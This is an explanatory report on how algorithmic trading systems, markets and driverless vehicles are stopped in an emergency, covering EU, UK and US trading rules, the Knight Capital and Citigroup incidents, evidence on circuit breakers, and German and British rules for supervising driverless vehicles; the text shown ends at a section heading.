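While the firm is trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must then respond "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit, and its response may include an orderly withdrawal from the market.

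Once a year, the firm must assess its algorithms and controls and write a validation report, which senior management must approve. It must also test whether the controls, including the kill functionality, still work at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This is a sensible test for a busy day, but a runaway algorithm might exceed those levels just when someone most needs to cancel orders.

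### When the exchange cancels the orders

A firm's kill functionality may fail together with the trading system it belongs to, which would be a common-cause failure. Exchanges and other trading venues therefore need their own. Under Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

- The member, or a client trading through the member's access, asks for it because it is technically unable to delete its own orders.
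- The order book contains erroneous duplicated orders.
- The market operator or the regulator has suspended the member.

The last of these gives the regulator some power over a firm that won't stop trading, but no kill switch of its own. The regulator initiates the suspension, and the venue cancels the orders. A firm's clearing member, which guarantees the firm's trades, can also ask the venue to suspend the firm's access.

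The venue's equipment doesn't depend on the firm's, but it reaches only the orders on that venue. A firm that trades on 13 exchanges and loses control of its system would have to contact all 13. The venue must also be able to cancel completed trades if its own trading system or volatility controls malfunction. A mistake by a member does not trigger that requirement, although venues must have a policy on cancelling trades that includes measures to minimise erroneous ones. (Pausing the market for everybody is a separate measure, which became prominent after the "flash crash" of 2010.)

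### The American rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the main duties. A firm's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and to prevent erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders with an abnormal price or size. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

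The American rule has no equivalent of Article 12. It focuses on keeping bad orders from reaching the market and leaves the firm to work out how to stop a system that is already sending them. The difference is smaller in practice, because the SEC can treat the lack of a plan for stopping such a system as a failure of risk control, as it did in the Knight case.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The account below follows the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

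One of Knight's systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

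In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. The technician who copied the code to Knight's eight servers missed one. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had finished. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

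Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and went back to the previous version, which is often a sensible repair. But the previous version contained the fault, so customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Kill functionality in the narrow sense of cancelling open orders probably would not have helped Knight much. Its orders were turning into trades so quickly that there were probably few left to cancel at any moment. Knight needed to disconnect the system from the market. The SEC criticised the firm for having no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect it.

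From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg to a group of staff, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it and no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at the account's limit might have acted within a second or so.

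Knight knew how to build such a stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not review its controls more widely.

The market access rule had been in force for about a year by then, so the law already covered this. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight settled it for $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the firm had already lost.

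### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth several thousand dollars, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but a data feed was down and the system used a price of minus 1 in place of the missing one. The screen therefore showed minus 58 million, the figure the trader expected.

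A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, which a trader could override alone, and this trader overrode all of them with one click. The "hard" blocks, which no trader could override, stopped some of the orders. Other controls caught more of the basket later, as the FCA's figures show:

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
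|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after they began trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The controls therefore stopped or suspended about 94 percent of the basket by value, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended. One broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first trades, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

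The orders began to reach the market at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader saw a large and growing short position in a risk system and went back to find the mistake. It took several attempts to cancel the basket. The cancellation went through at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the selling started and about three and a half minutes after the trader saw that something was wrong. At the average rate of about $100 million a minute, sales in those last three and a half minutes came to roughly $350 million. The FCA did not explain why the earlier attempts failed or include them in its summary of the breaches.

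Cancelling still helped far more here than it would have at Knight, because the algorithm was meant to spread the orders over the day and most of the basket was unsold when the trader withdrew it. People have more time to use the kill functionality when an algorithm trades more slowly.

The people whose job was to watch the algorithms didn't raise the alarm. The system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds. The team that normally monitored them was away on planned leave. The desk covering for it was busy phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling, and didn't pass the alerts on. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. That team sent an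 email about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The PRA concluded that the real-time monitoring was ineffective.

A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup had used one on its New York desk since 2013 but had not introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

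The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly given the firm feedback about its trading controls since 2018. It fined Citigroup £33.88 million and the FCA fined the firm £27.77 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

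Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard limit of $4 billion per basket, the same as in New York. The limit would block another $444 billion basket, but not a $58 million basket entered at 50 times its proper size, which would come to $2.9 billion. The firm would still depend on its other controls to catch an error of that size.

### What regulators have found and asked for since

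The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and the firms' self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Testing was weaker. Some firms considered too narrow a range of market conditions, and some had no formal procedures.

Compliance staff at some firms also knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. Those staff must have access to the kill functionality, or to someone who does, and they can't judge when to use it if they don't know what normal trading looks like. The published findings don't cover the kill functionality itself. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two of the ten firms for attestations (formal confirmations) that they would make the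 required improvements.

ESMA's most recent guidance is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February. It followed a review of pre-trade controls that regulators began after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, apparently the one that coincided with Citigroup's mistake. The briefing isn't binding, but it addresses several weaknesses that a firm could otherwise overlook:

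- A firm should consider retesting an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch, its limits or its alerts.
- The same applies when a firm retrains a machine learning component. Small adjustments can also add up to a material change that nobody has tested.
- A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend or terminate the trading without that company's consent or help.
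- Having a person approve each order does not take a system outside the rules if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity.

The guidance on outside suppliers is probably the most useful in an emergency. A firm that has to call its software supplier before it can stop trading doesn't really have kill functionality, even if the supplier is always available.

RTS 6 still applies in Britain. As of early October 2026, the FCA does not seem to have replaced it as a whole with rules in its own Handbook, though in October 2025 it amended the RTS 6 article on annual self-assessment to refer to a Handbook rule. The FCA has also consulted on moving a different set of inherited EU rules, the MiFID Organisational Regulation, into the Handbook.

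Neither jurisdiction seems to have adopted a separate rule for AI-based trading. A trading algorithm that learns is subject to the same duties as any other, including those in Article 12. In the European Union, ESMA has pointed out that the AI Act may also apply if the algorithm meets its definition of an AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading, so its strictest requirements would not normally apply.

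## Do circuit breakers calm markets?

A circuit breaker pauses trading for everybody, in one share or in a whole market, when prices move past a set limit, whereas kill functionality withdraws one firm's orders. The pause is meant to give traders time to think and buyers time to arrive. Critics argue that traders who see prices nearing the limit may rush to sell before the pause locks them in. There is evidence for both views, and much seems to depend on where the limits are and how long the pause lasts.

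### From the limit to the reopening auction

Suppose a share has a reference price of €100, and the exchange pauses trading if the price falls by 10 percent. A large seller uses up the waiting buy orders until the next trade would take place below €90. The exchange then stops matching orders but keeps accepting them for five minutes. It reopens with an auction in which every trade takes place at the single price that allows the most shares to change hands.

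| Possible price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| €96 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| €94 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| €91 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The share reopens at €94 because the five-minute pause gave buyers who had no orders in the market when the selling began time to send some. If the company had just announced that its main factory had burned down, few of them would have bid, and the auction price might have been €80. The limit responds only to the price, so it halts trading whether the fall comes from a mistake or from bad news. A pause after real news is a bit like a spurious trip, since it delays a fall that was going to happen anyway.

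Exchanges use two kinds of reference price. A static one, such as the price at the last auction, stays fixed for some time, while a dynamic one follows recent trades. A share that slides by 1 percent every ten minutes may never cross a dynamic limit of 3 percent, but it will cross a static limit of 10 percent within two hours. A sudden drop of 4 percent will cross the dynamic limit but not, by itself, the static one.

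### Why European exchanges set their own limits

Article 48(5) of MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading when a price moves significantly in a short period. It doesn't specify what percentage move counts as significant. Exchanges must set limits that suit the liquidity of each type of asset (how easily people can trade it without moving the price), the design of the market and its types of user.

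The EU amended the article in 2024, after the energy crisis of 2022. Exchanges must now also be able to halt trading in "emergency situations", and they must publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their main settings. If an exchange fails to act and trading becomes disorderly, the national regulator can intervene.

The amendment also required ESMA to draft technical standards, but "without prejudice to the discretion" of exchanges in designing their mechanisms. ESMA sent its draft, RTS 7a, to the Commission on 10 April 2025. According to ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025), an exchange may choose between trading halts and price collars, which reject trades outside a set range while trading continues inside it. The exchange must use both static and dynamic limits unless it can show its regulator that one kind is enough. Some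 respondents wanted to justify that choice only if the regulator asked, but ESMA refused.

ESMA was more flexible about bonds. Respondents explained that traders mostly work out bond prices away from the exchange, so a large jump between two trades on the exchange often isn't a sign of disorder. Venues without a central order book or periodic auctions may therefore use other arrangements that halt or constrain trading. Every venue must have a documented method for setting its limits and, under ESMA's proposal, review it at least once a year. The method must account for the instrument's volatility, prices in related markets and how often the breaker has operated in previous years.

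The draft does not seem to have become law by early October 2026, although the Commission had three months to decide on it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026), adopted that February, covers another part of the same ESMA report, on trading volumes, and leaves out circuit breakers. The Commission had postponed many other financial standards until after 1 October 2027, but circuit breakers are not among the examples in Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non-essential level 2 acts* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA issues second statement on the transition* (2025) explains that the amended directive generally applies once each country has put it into national law.

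Until the new standards apply, exchanges follow the older RTS 7 and ESMA's guidelines. The guidelines, which ESMA (2017) issued before MiFID II took effect, require an exchange to announce at once that it has halted trading, what type of halt it is, and when the halt ends.

There is a case for letting each exchange set its own limits, because a limit that rarely affects a large German carmaker could halt a small Baltic company several times a week. But many European shares trade on more than one venue, and a halt on one does not automatically stop trading on the others. An exchange that is important for trading in a share must notify the authorities, who decide whether the other venues should halt too. This takes longer than an automatic rule, and a flash crash can be over in minutes.

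### The American thresholds

American exchanges have common rules for pausing trading because the same share can trade on any of more than a dozen exchanges. When one exchange pauses alone, orders may go to another.

The market-wide circuit breaker uses the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and measures its fall from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 4,000 points, the limits are:

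| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 3,720 | All exchanges halt for 15 minutes |
| 13 percent | 3,480 | All exchanges halt for 15 minutes |
| 20 percent | 3,200 | Trading ends for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. There is no limit on rises.

Because the reference price is the previous close, losses from earlier days don't count toward a halt. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by 4.8 percent one day and 6.0 percent the next, or about 10.5 percent altogether. Neither day's fall reached the 7 percent threshold, so the circuit breakers did not halt trading.

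Single shares have a faster rule called limit up-limit down. For most of the day, shares in large companies that cost more than $3 may trade only within 5 percent of their average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $50, no exchange may execute a trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the lowest asking price drops to $47.50 and doesn't recover within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

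The 15 seconds are useful because a single careless order may briefly push the price to the edge of the band, and new buyers can clear that order without a halt.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The limit up-limit down rule was a response to an afternoon when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described the collapse and recovery in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

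At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set its algorithm to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then began reselling them to one another. Those trades raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though there were few new buyers. The E-mini fell more than 5 percent from 2:41 to just before 2:45:28.

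At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's automatic system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose.

This is probably the best-known evidence for circuit breakers. A five-second pause is too short for a person to reconsider anything, but long enough for trading programs to update their prices and for new orders to arrive. Nobody can test what would have happened without the pause, and buyers might have come anyway.

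The pause also did little for individual shares. Many trading firms had switched off their systems because prices were moving so strangely, and buyers kept withdrawing from shares after the futures began to recover. The exchanges had to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from where they had been moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not help either, because it then required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell just over 9 percent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its shares under its own rules, but other exchanges kept trading them. The following month, the SEC approved the first pauses for single shares that applied across exchanges. The current price bands began replacing them in 2013.

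### Too many pauses on 24 August 2015

The new bands had their hardest early test on a Monday morning when worries about China sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. Trading paused 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, with most of the pauses in the funds.

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares but has its own price on the exchange. Trading firms keep this price close to the value of the basket. If the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. To do this, they need to know what those shares are worth and be able to sell them.

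That morning, many shares had not opened, and trading in others was paused. The trading firms could no longer value the funds with much confidence, so they offered lower prices or withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at its lowest point, while the index was down only about 5 percent. Anyone whose automatic order sold the fund at that moment lost far more than the fall in the index justified.

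The pauses then slowed the recovery. After a fund reopened at a price that was much too low, its new band formed around that price, so it could rise only a little before it hit the upper limit and trading paused again. Each pause might have been sensible for one share, but hundreds together removed information that other traders needed. This problem is hard to find by studying one share at a time because the harm from a pause depends on how many others are happening.

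Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure. If an auction can't match the orders within its permitted price range, the pause now continues and the range widens step by step. A badly mispriced fund can therefore return to a reasonable price in a single reopening.

### Four days in China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 percent, it stopped for the day.

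On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the first limit just after 1 pm. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index hit the second limit about six minutes later. On 7 January it hit the first limit within 15 minutes of the opening and the second within about two minutes of the restart, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes in all. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and acknowledged that the rule might have had a magnet effect, drawing prices towards the limits.

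The two limits were close together. From a previous close of 4,000, the Chinese rule would have halted trading at 3,800 and closed the market at 3,720, only 80 points lower. The American rule leaves 240 points between its first and second limits, and the second brings only a 15-minute halt. An investor in Shanghai who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately.

The circuit breaker wasn't the only cause. Investors were also worried about weak manufacturing and a falling currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with the rule already suspended, the index fell about another 5 percent. But worries about manufacturing don't explain well why prices fell so quickly in the minutes after each restart.

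### The four halts of March 2020

The American market-wide rule stopped trading four times as Covid-19 spread, each time at the 7 percent limit.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2 percent |

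The index did not fall quickly from the first limit to the second, the way China's index had. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. It recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute pause. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022.

The closing prices are weak evidence either way. The index closed below its 7 percent limit on three of the four days, but a halt could still have been useful if it made the decline more orderly. The working group's members also had an interest in finding that their own rule worked.

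March 2020 is a weaker test of the magnet effect than it appears. Three of the halts came within about five minutes of the opening, after most of the bad news had arrived overnight, so traders had little time to see the limit approaching and rush to sell. The index approached the limit over several hours of trading only on 18 March. On 16 March it fell 12 percent, but the second halt couldn't have been triggered in the last 35 minutes of the day because that limit no longer applied.

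### What a magnet effect would look like

A price near a limit is likely to hit it even if the limit has no effect on trading. Suppose an index moves at random, with a standard deviation of 2 percent over the rest of the day. The chance that it hits a limit before the close is about 13 percent if the limit is 3 percent away, and about 62 percent if it is 1 percent away. Researchers therefore have to show that prices approach a limit faster, or hit it more often, than they would without the limit.

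Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell earlier, which can push the price into the limit. This can happen without panic. A fund that needs cash by the evening is acting sensibly if it sells when the price is down 6 percent because it may be unable to sell at 7 percent.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing found another reason in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a mathematical model with two groups of investors who disagree about how well shares will do. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can sell some as prices fall and repay part of the debt. During a halt they can't sell, and a large enough fall could wipe them out, so they have to repay all their debt before a halt begins.

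The pessimists must buy the shares that the optimists sell, and they will do so only at a price they find attractive. So when trading stops, the pessimists' valuation sets the price. Investors know this in advance, so the price is lower and more volatile even before it nears the limit. The extra volatility makes a halt more likely, and the effect grows as the price approaches the limit.

Surprisingly, the circuit breaker in the model amplifies volatility more when pessimists own a smaller share of the wealth. Suppose optimists think a share is worth €110, pessimists think it is worth €90, and the ordinary price is an average weighted by wealth. If each group has half the wealth, the price is €100 and has to fall by €10 to reach the pessimists' valuation. If the optimists have 80 percent, the price is €106 and has to fall by €16. This kind of limit therefore does the most harm in a market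 full of confident borrowers, which is also the kind of market regulators tend to worry about.

But the model has no mistaken orders and no delay before buyers arrive, so it leaves out the problems a pause could fix. Its main version also closes the market for the rest of the day, so it fits China's 7 percent limit much better than a five-second or even a 15-minute pause, during which a borrower faces far less risk.

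### What the trading data show

The American trading halt of 27 October 1997 looks like an example of the magnet effect. The limits were then 350 and 550 points on the Dow Jones index. After the first limit stopped trading for half an hour, the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, and the second limit closed the market early. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied New York Stock Exchange trading that day and found signs that traders had hurried to trade before the halt. Prices recovered much of the loss the next day. However, this evidence comes from a single day, and the limits were small by present standards, with 350 points equal to about 4.5 percent of the index.

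Daily price limits on single shares give researchers many more cases to study. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) used five-minute price changes from Taiwan, mostly in 1998, when a share could move by at most 7 percent a day. Prices clearly sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. This pattern fits eager buyers better than the frightened sellers in the usual argument.

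Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hit its limit went into a five-minute auction. Taiwan's limit could block trades past a set price until the next day. The two results could differ because traders hurry mainly to avoid being locked in for a long time, though the markets differed in other ways too.

Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared trading halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar periods in which prices moved the same way but trading continued. On the first full trading day afterwards, volume was 230 percent higher following a halt and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. The extra volatility faded within hours. Exchange staff ordered these halts because of news or a surplus of orders on one side, so they weren't automatic circuit breakers. Some may also have come with more important news than the comparison could account for.

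Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order records to study the automatic pauses that American exchanges introduced after the flash crash. The pauses tended to interrupt a price trend and helped the market find a suitable price. But they raised volatility afterwards and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. If "calm" means smaller price movements in the next few minutes, the pauses did not calm the market. They did better at stopping a run of trades at prices that few people would have accepted with time to look.

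A pause can be worthwhile when a mistake causes the fall. Citigroup's trader took about three and a half minutes to cancel the mistaken basket of shares in 2022, so a five-minute pause would have been long enough to withdraw the remaining orders. A pause helps much less when the market is falling because investors have borrowed too much. It gives them time to find cash, but they still have to repay the debt, and if the next limit is near and would end trading for the day, they have a reason to sell as soon as trading restarts.

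## Who must be able to stop a driverless vehicle in Germany, the UK and Japan?

If someone cuts the power to a driverless car's computers at 50 km/h, the car rolls on without steering or controlled braking. If it brakes to a halt, it may stop on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. Vehicle rules therefore aim for a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop in a suitable place. The vehicle must do most of this itself, because a remote supervisor may react too late or may have lost the connection. Germany, the UK and Japan differ less on this than on who is responsible for the vehicle and whether that must be a person or can be a company.

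### Where should the vehicle stop?

Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 2003) defines the minimal risk condition as one in which the vehicle stops itself in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights, with due regard for the traffic around it. Either the vehicle or its remote supervisor can initiate this stop.

"The safest place possible" leaves much to the designer's judgment, because a safer place to stop is usually further away. A 2022 ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), sets the detailed rules. It uses a braking rate of 2.4 metres per second squared for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, and 6 for others. From 50 km/h, a vehicle stops in about 40 metres and nearly six seconds at the lower rate, and in about 16 metres at the higher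 rate.

If the nearest lay-by is 200 metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h needs another 36 seconds to reach it. If it is stopping because a sensor is failing, it has to drive with that sensor for those 36 seconds. The ordinance therefore allows a vehicle with a defect, after its initial braking, to continue to its stopping place only at walking pace with its hazard lights on. At 5 km/h, the 200 metres take almost two and a half minutes. A serious collision is unlikely at that speed, but such a slow vehicle may be a nuisance or even a danger on a fast road.

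One scenario shows how the three systems work. A shuttle without a steering wheel is carrying six passengers along its approved route. Roadworks block its lane, and the only way past crosses a solid white line. Before the shuttle gets past, its data link fails.

### Germany: a named person with an engineering qualification

Germany passed its law on driverless vehicles in 2021. In its bill, the government argued that Germany had to write its own rules because no harmonised international ones existed.

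The law covers vehicles that drive themselves within an approved operating area. Engineers call this level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale from the standards body SAE International. The vehicle must be able to operate without a driver or constant monitoring, but it must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

At the roadworks, the shuttle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it must put itself into the minimal risk condition. It then proposes a way round and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic, but the shuttle does the driving. In some situations, the supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, which the shuttle must check. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the shuttle must stop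 instead.

A supervisor who misreads a camera picture therefore can't simply steer the shuttle into a road worker. But the check uses the shuttle's own sensors, so if they missed the worker, the check may miss the worker too. The supervisor's separate look at the camera picture is the main protection against this common-cause failure.

If the link fails before the supervisor has approved a manoeuvre, the shuttle stays where it is. If it fails while the shuttle is on the wrong side of the white line, the shuttle must again reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Since the law calls for the safest place possible, it would presumably finish passing the roadworks and pull in beyond them. The EU machinery regulation leaves this choice less clear for driverless machines. An intruder on the radio link must trigger a stop, just as a lost signal does.

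Getting the shuttle moving again is harder, because a vehicle without conventional controls may leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates it, and the supervisor has no link to the shuttle. Someone may have to go to the shuttle and drive it with a handheld control, which the ordinance allows at walking pace from no more than 6 metres away.

This is manageable for one shuttle but much less so for a fleet. If a mobile network failed and 100 shuttles stopped at once, five recovery crews that needed 20 minutes for each vehicle would take nearly seven hours to clear them. Even if each stop were fail-safe for the shuttle itself, that many stopped vehicles in one city could block ambulances. The ordinance requires the immediate removal of a stopped vehicle that endangers traffic, but it sets no minimum number of crews that a company must keep ready.

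### When must the supervisor press the button?

The supervisor and the passengers can each deactivate the vehicle at any time. The vehicle then brings itself into the minimal risk condition instead of just switching off.

The supervisor's duty to deactivate the driving function is narrower than the power to do so. The supervisor must deactivate it without delay once the vehicle signals that this is necessary, but a vehicle that has not detected its own fault sends no such signal. The supervisor must also evaluate the vehicle's status signals and take any safety measures needed in response, but these signals also come from the vehicle. The list of duties does not explicitly require a supervisor to stop a shuttle seen on camera heading for a ditch, though the supervisor obviously should, and a court might well find it negligent not to. The law does not require constant monitoring either, so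 the supervisor may not be watching.

After a stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. Before ending the stop, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. This requirement is stricter than those for resetting an emergency stop button on a machine. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the vehicle until the defect is repaired. If the stopped vehicle is endangering traffic, the supervisor can investigate after it has been removed.

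The vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it at its own expense, must show that it can be deactivated at all times throughout the operating area. If this is no longer assured, the authority that approved the area must revoke its approval. An appeal does not delay the revocation, so the keeper can't continue operating there while the appeal is pending.

### Should a company be allowed to do the supervising?

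A technical supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, electrical or vehicle engineering. The supervisor also needs training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and a clean enough record. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them every year, and the training must end with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

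In February 2026, the digital industry association Bitkom proposed in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* that a legal person, such as a company, should also be able to hold the role.

There are practical reasons for this. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. The vehicle's keeper must report every change of personnel to the authority and supply documents such as a criminal record certificate. Companies also find the required qualifications too high, according to a 2024 Fraunhofer study summarised in the German parliament research service's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026).

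However, a duty is easier to enforce against a named person with an engineering qualification than against a department. A company might formally hold the role while an overworked trainee watches 30 screens. But the law could let a company hold the role and still require it to name a qualified person for every shift. That would remove much of the paperwork and keep the safeguard.

Parliament has not made the change so far. The Bundestag passed an amending law on 26 March 2026 (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026), but the Road Traffic Act as amended on 12 May still defines the supervisor as a natural person.

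Germany also has very little experience that could settle the argument. The Federal Motor Transport Authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had a level 4 operating permit. About 250 vehicles had permits for testing level 3 or 4 functions, and around 15 bus and shuttle projects were running. Under a test permit, the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle must be on site. These projects therefore provide little evidence of how well a supervisor can stop a vehicle from a distant control room, even though Germany has had detailed rules on remote supervision since 2022.

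### Britain: a company that answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the responsibility between two roles, and one company can hold both. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, the vehicle must also have a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

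Under the Act, a vehicle isn't driving "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. The vehicle therefore has to be safe enough without that person, and a developer can't get it authorised by arguing that a member of staff is always ready to press the stop button.

At the roadworks, the British operator would have to notice that the shuttle was stuck and respond. The Act does not specify whether an employee may approve a route across the white line, or how soon the shuttle must stop after losing its link. Those details are left to the regulations and to the conditions of each authorisation and licence. If an employee steered the shuttle remotely, it would no longer be driving autonomously under the Act, because a person would be controlling it.

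### Cars with someone at the wheel

Some self-driving cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who may do something else while the car drives but must be ready to take over. The car hands back control with a transition demand, a warning that the person must take over within a set time. The Act requires the warning to be noticeable and to give the person enough time to take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. It must also deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, for example because they have fallen asleep or had a heart attack.

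While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how it drives. That protection ends when the time to take over runs out, so the length of the warning determines both how long the person has to look up and when responsibility passes to them from the company.

Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the system can issue a demand for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally starts its emergency stop no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand begins. At 95 km/h, the highest speed Germany has approved for such a system, the car travels about 264 metres in that time. Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold these systems in Germany, but in early 2026 both announced that they were dropping them because of high costs and weak customer demand.

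### What British law already allows

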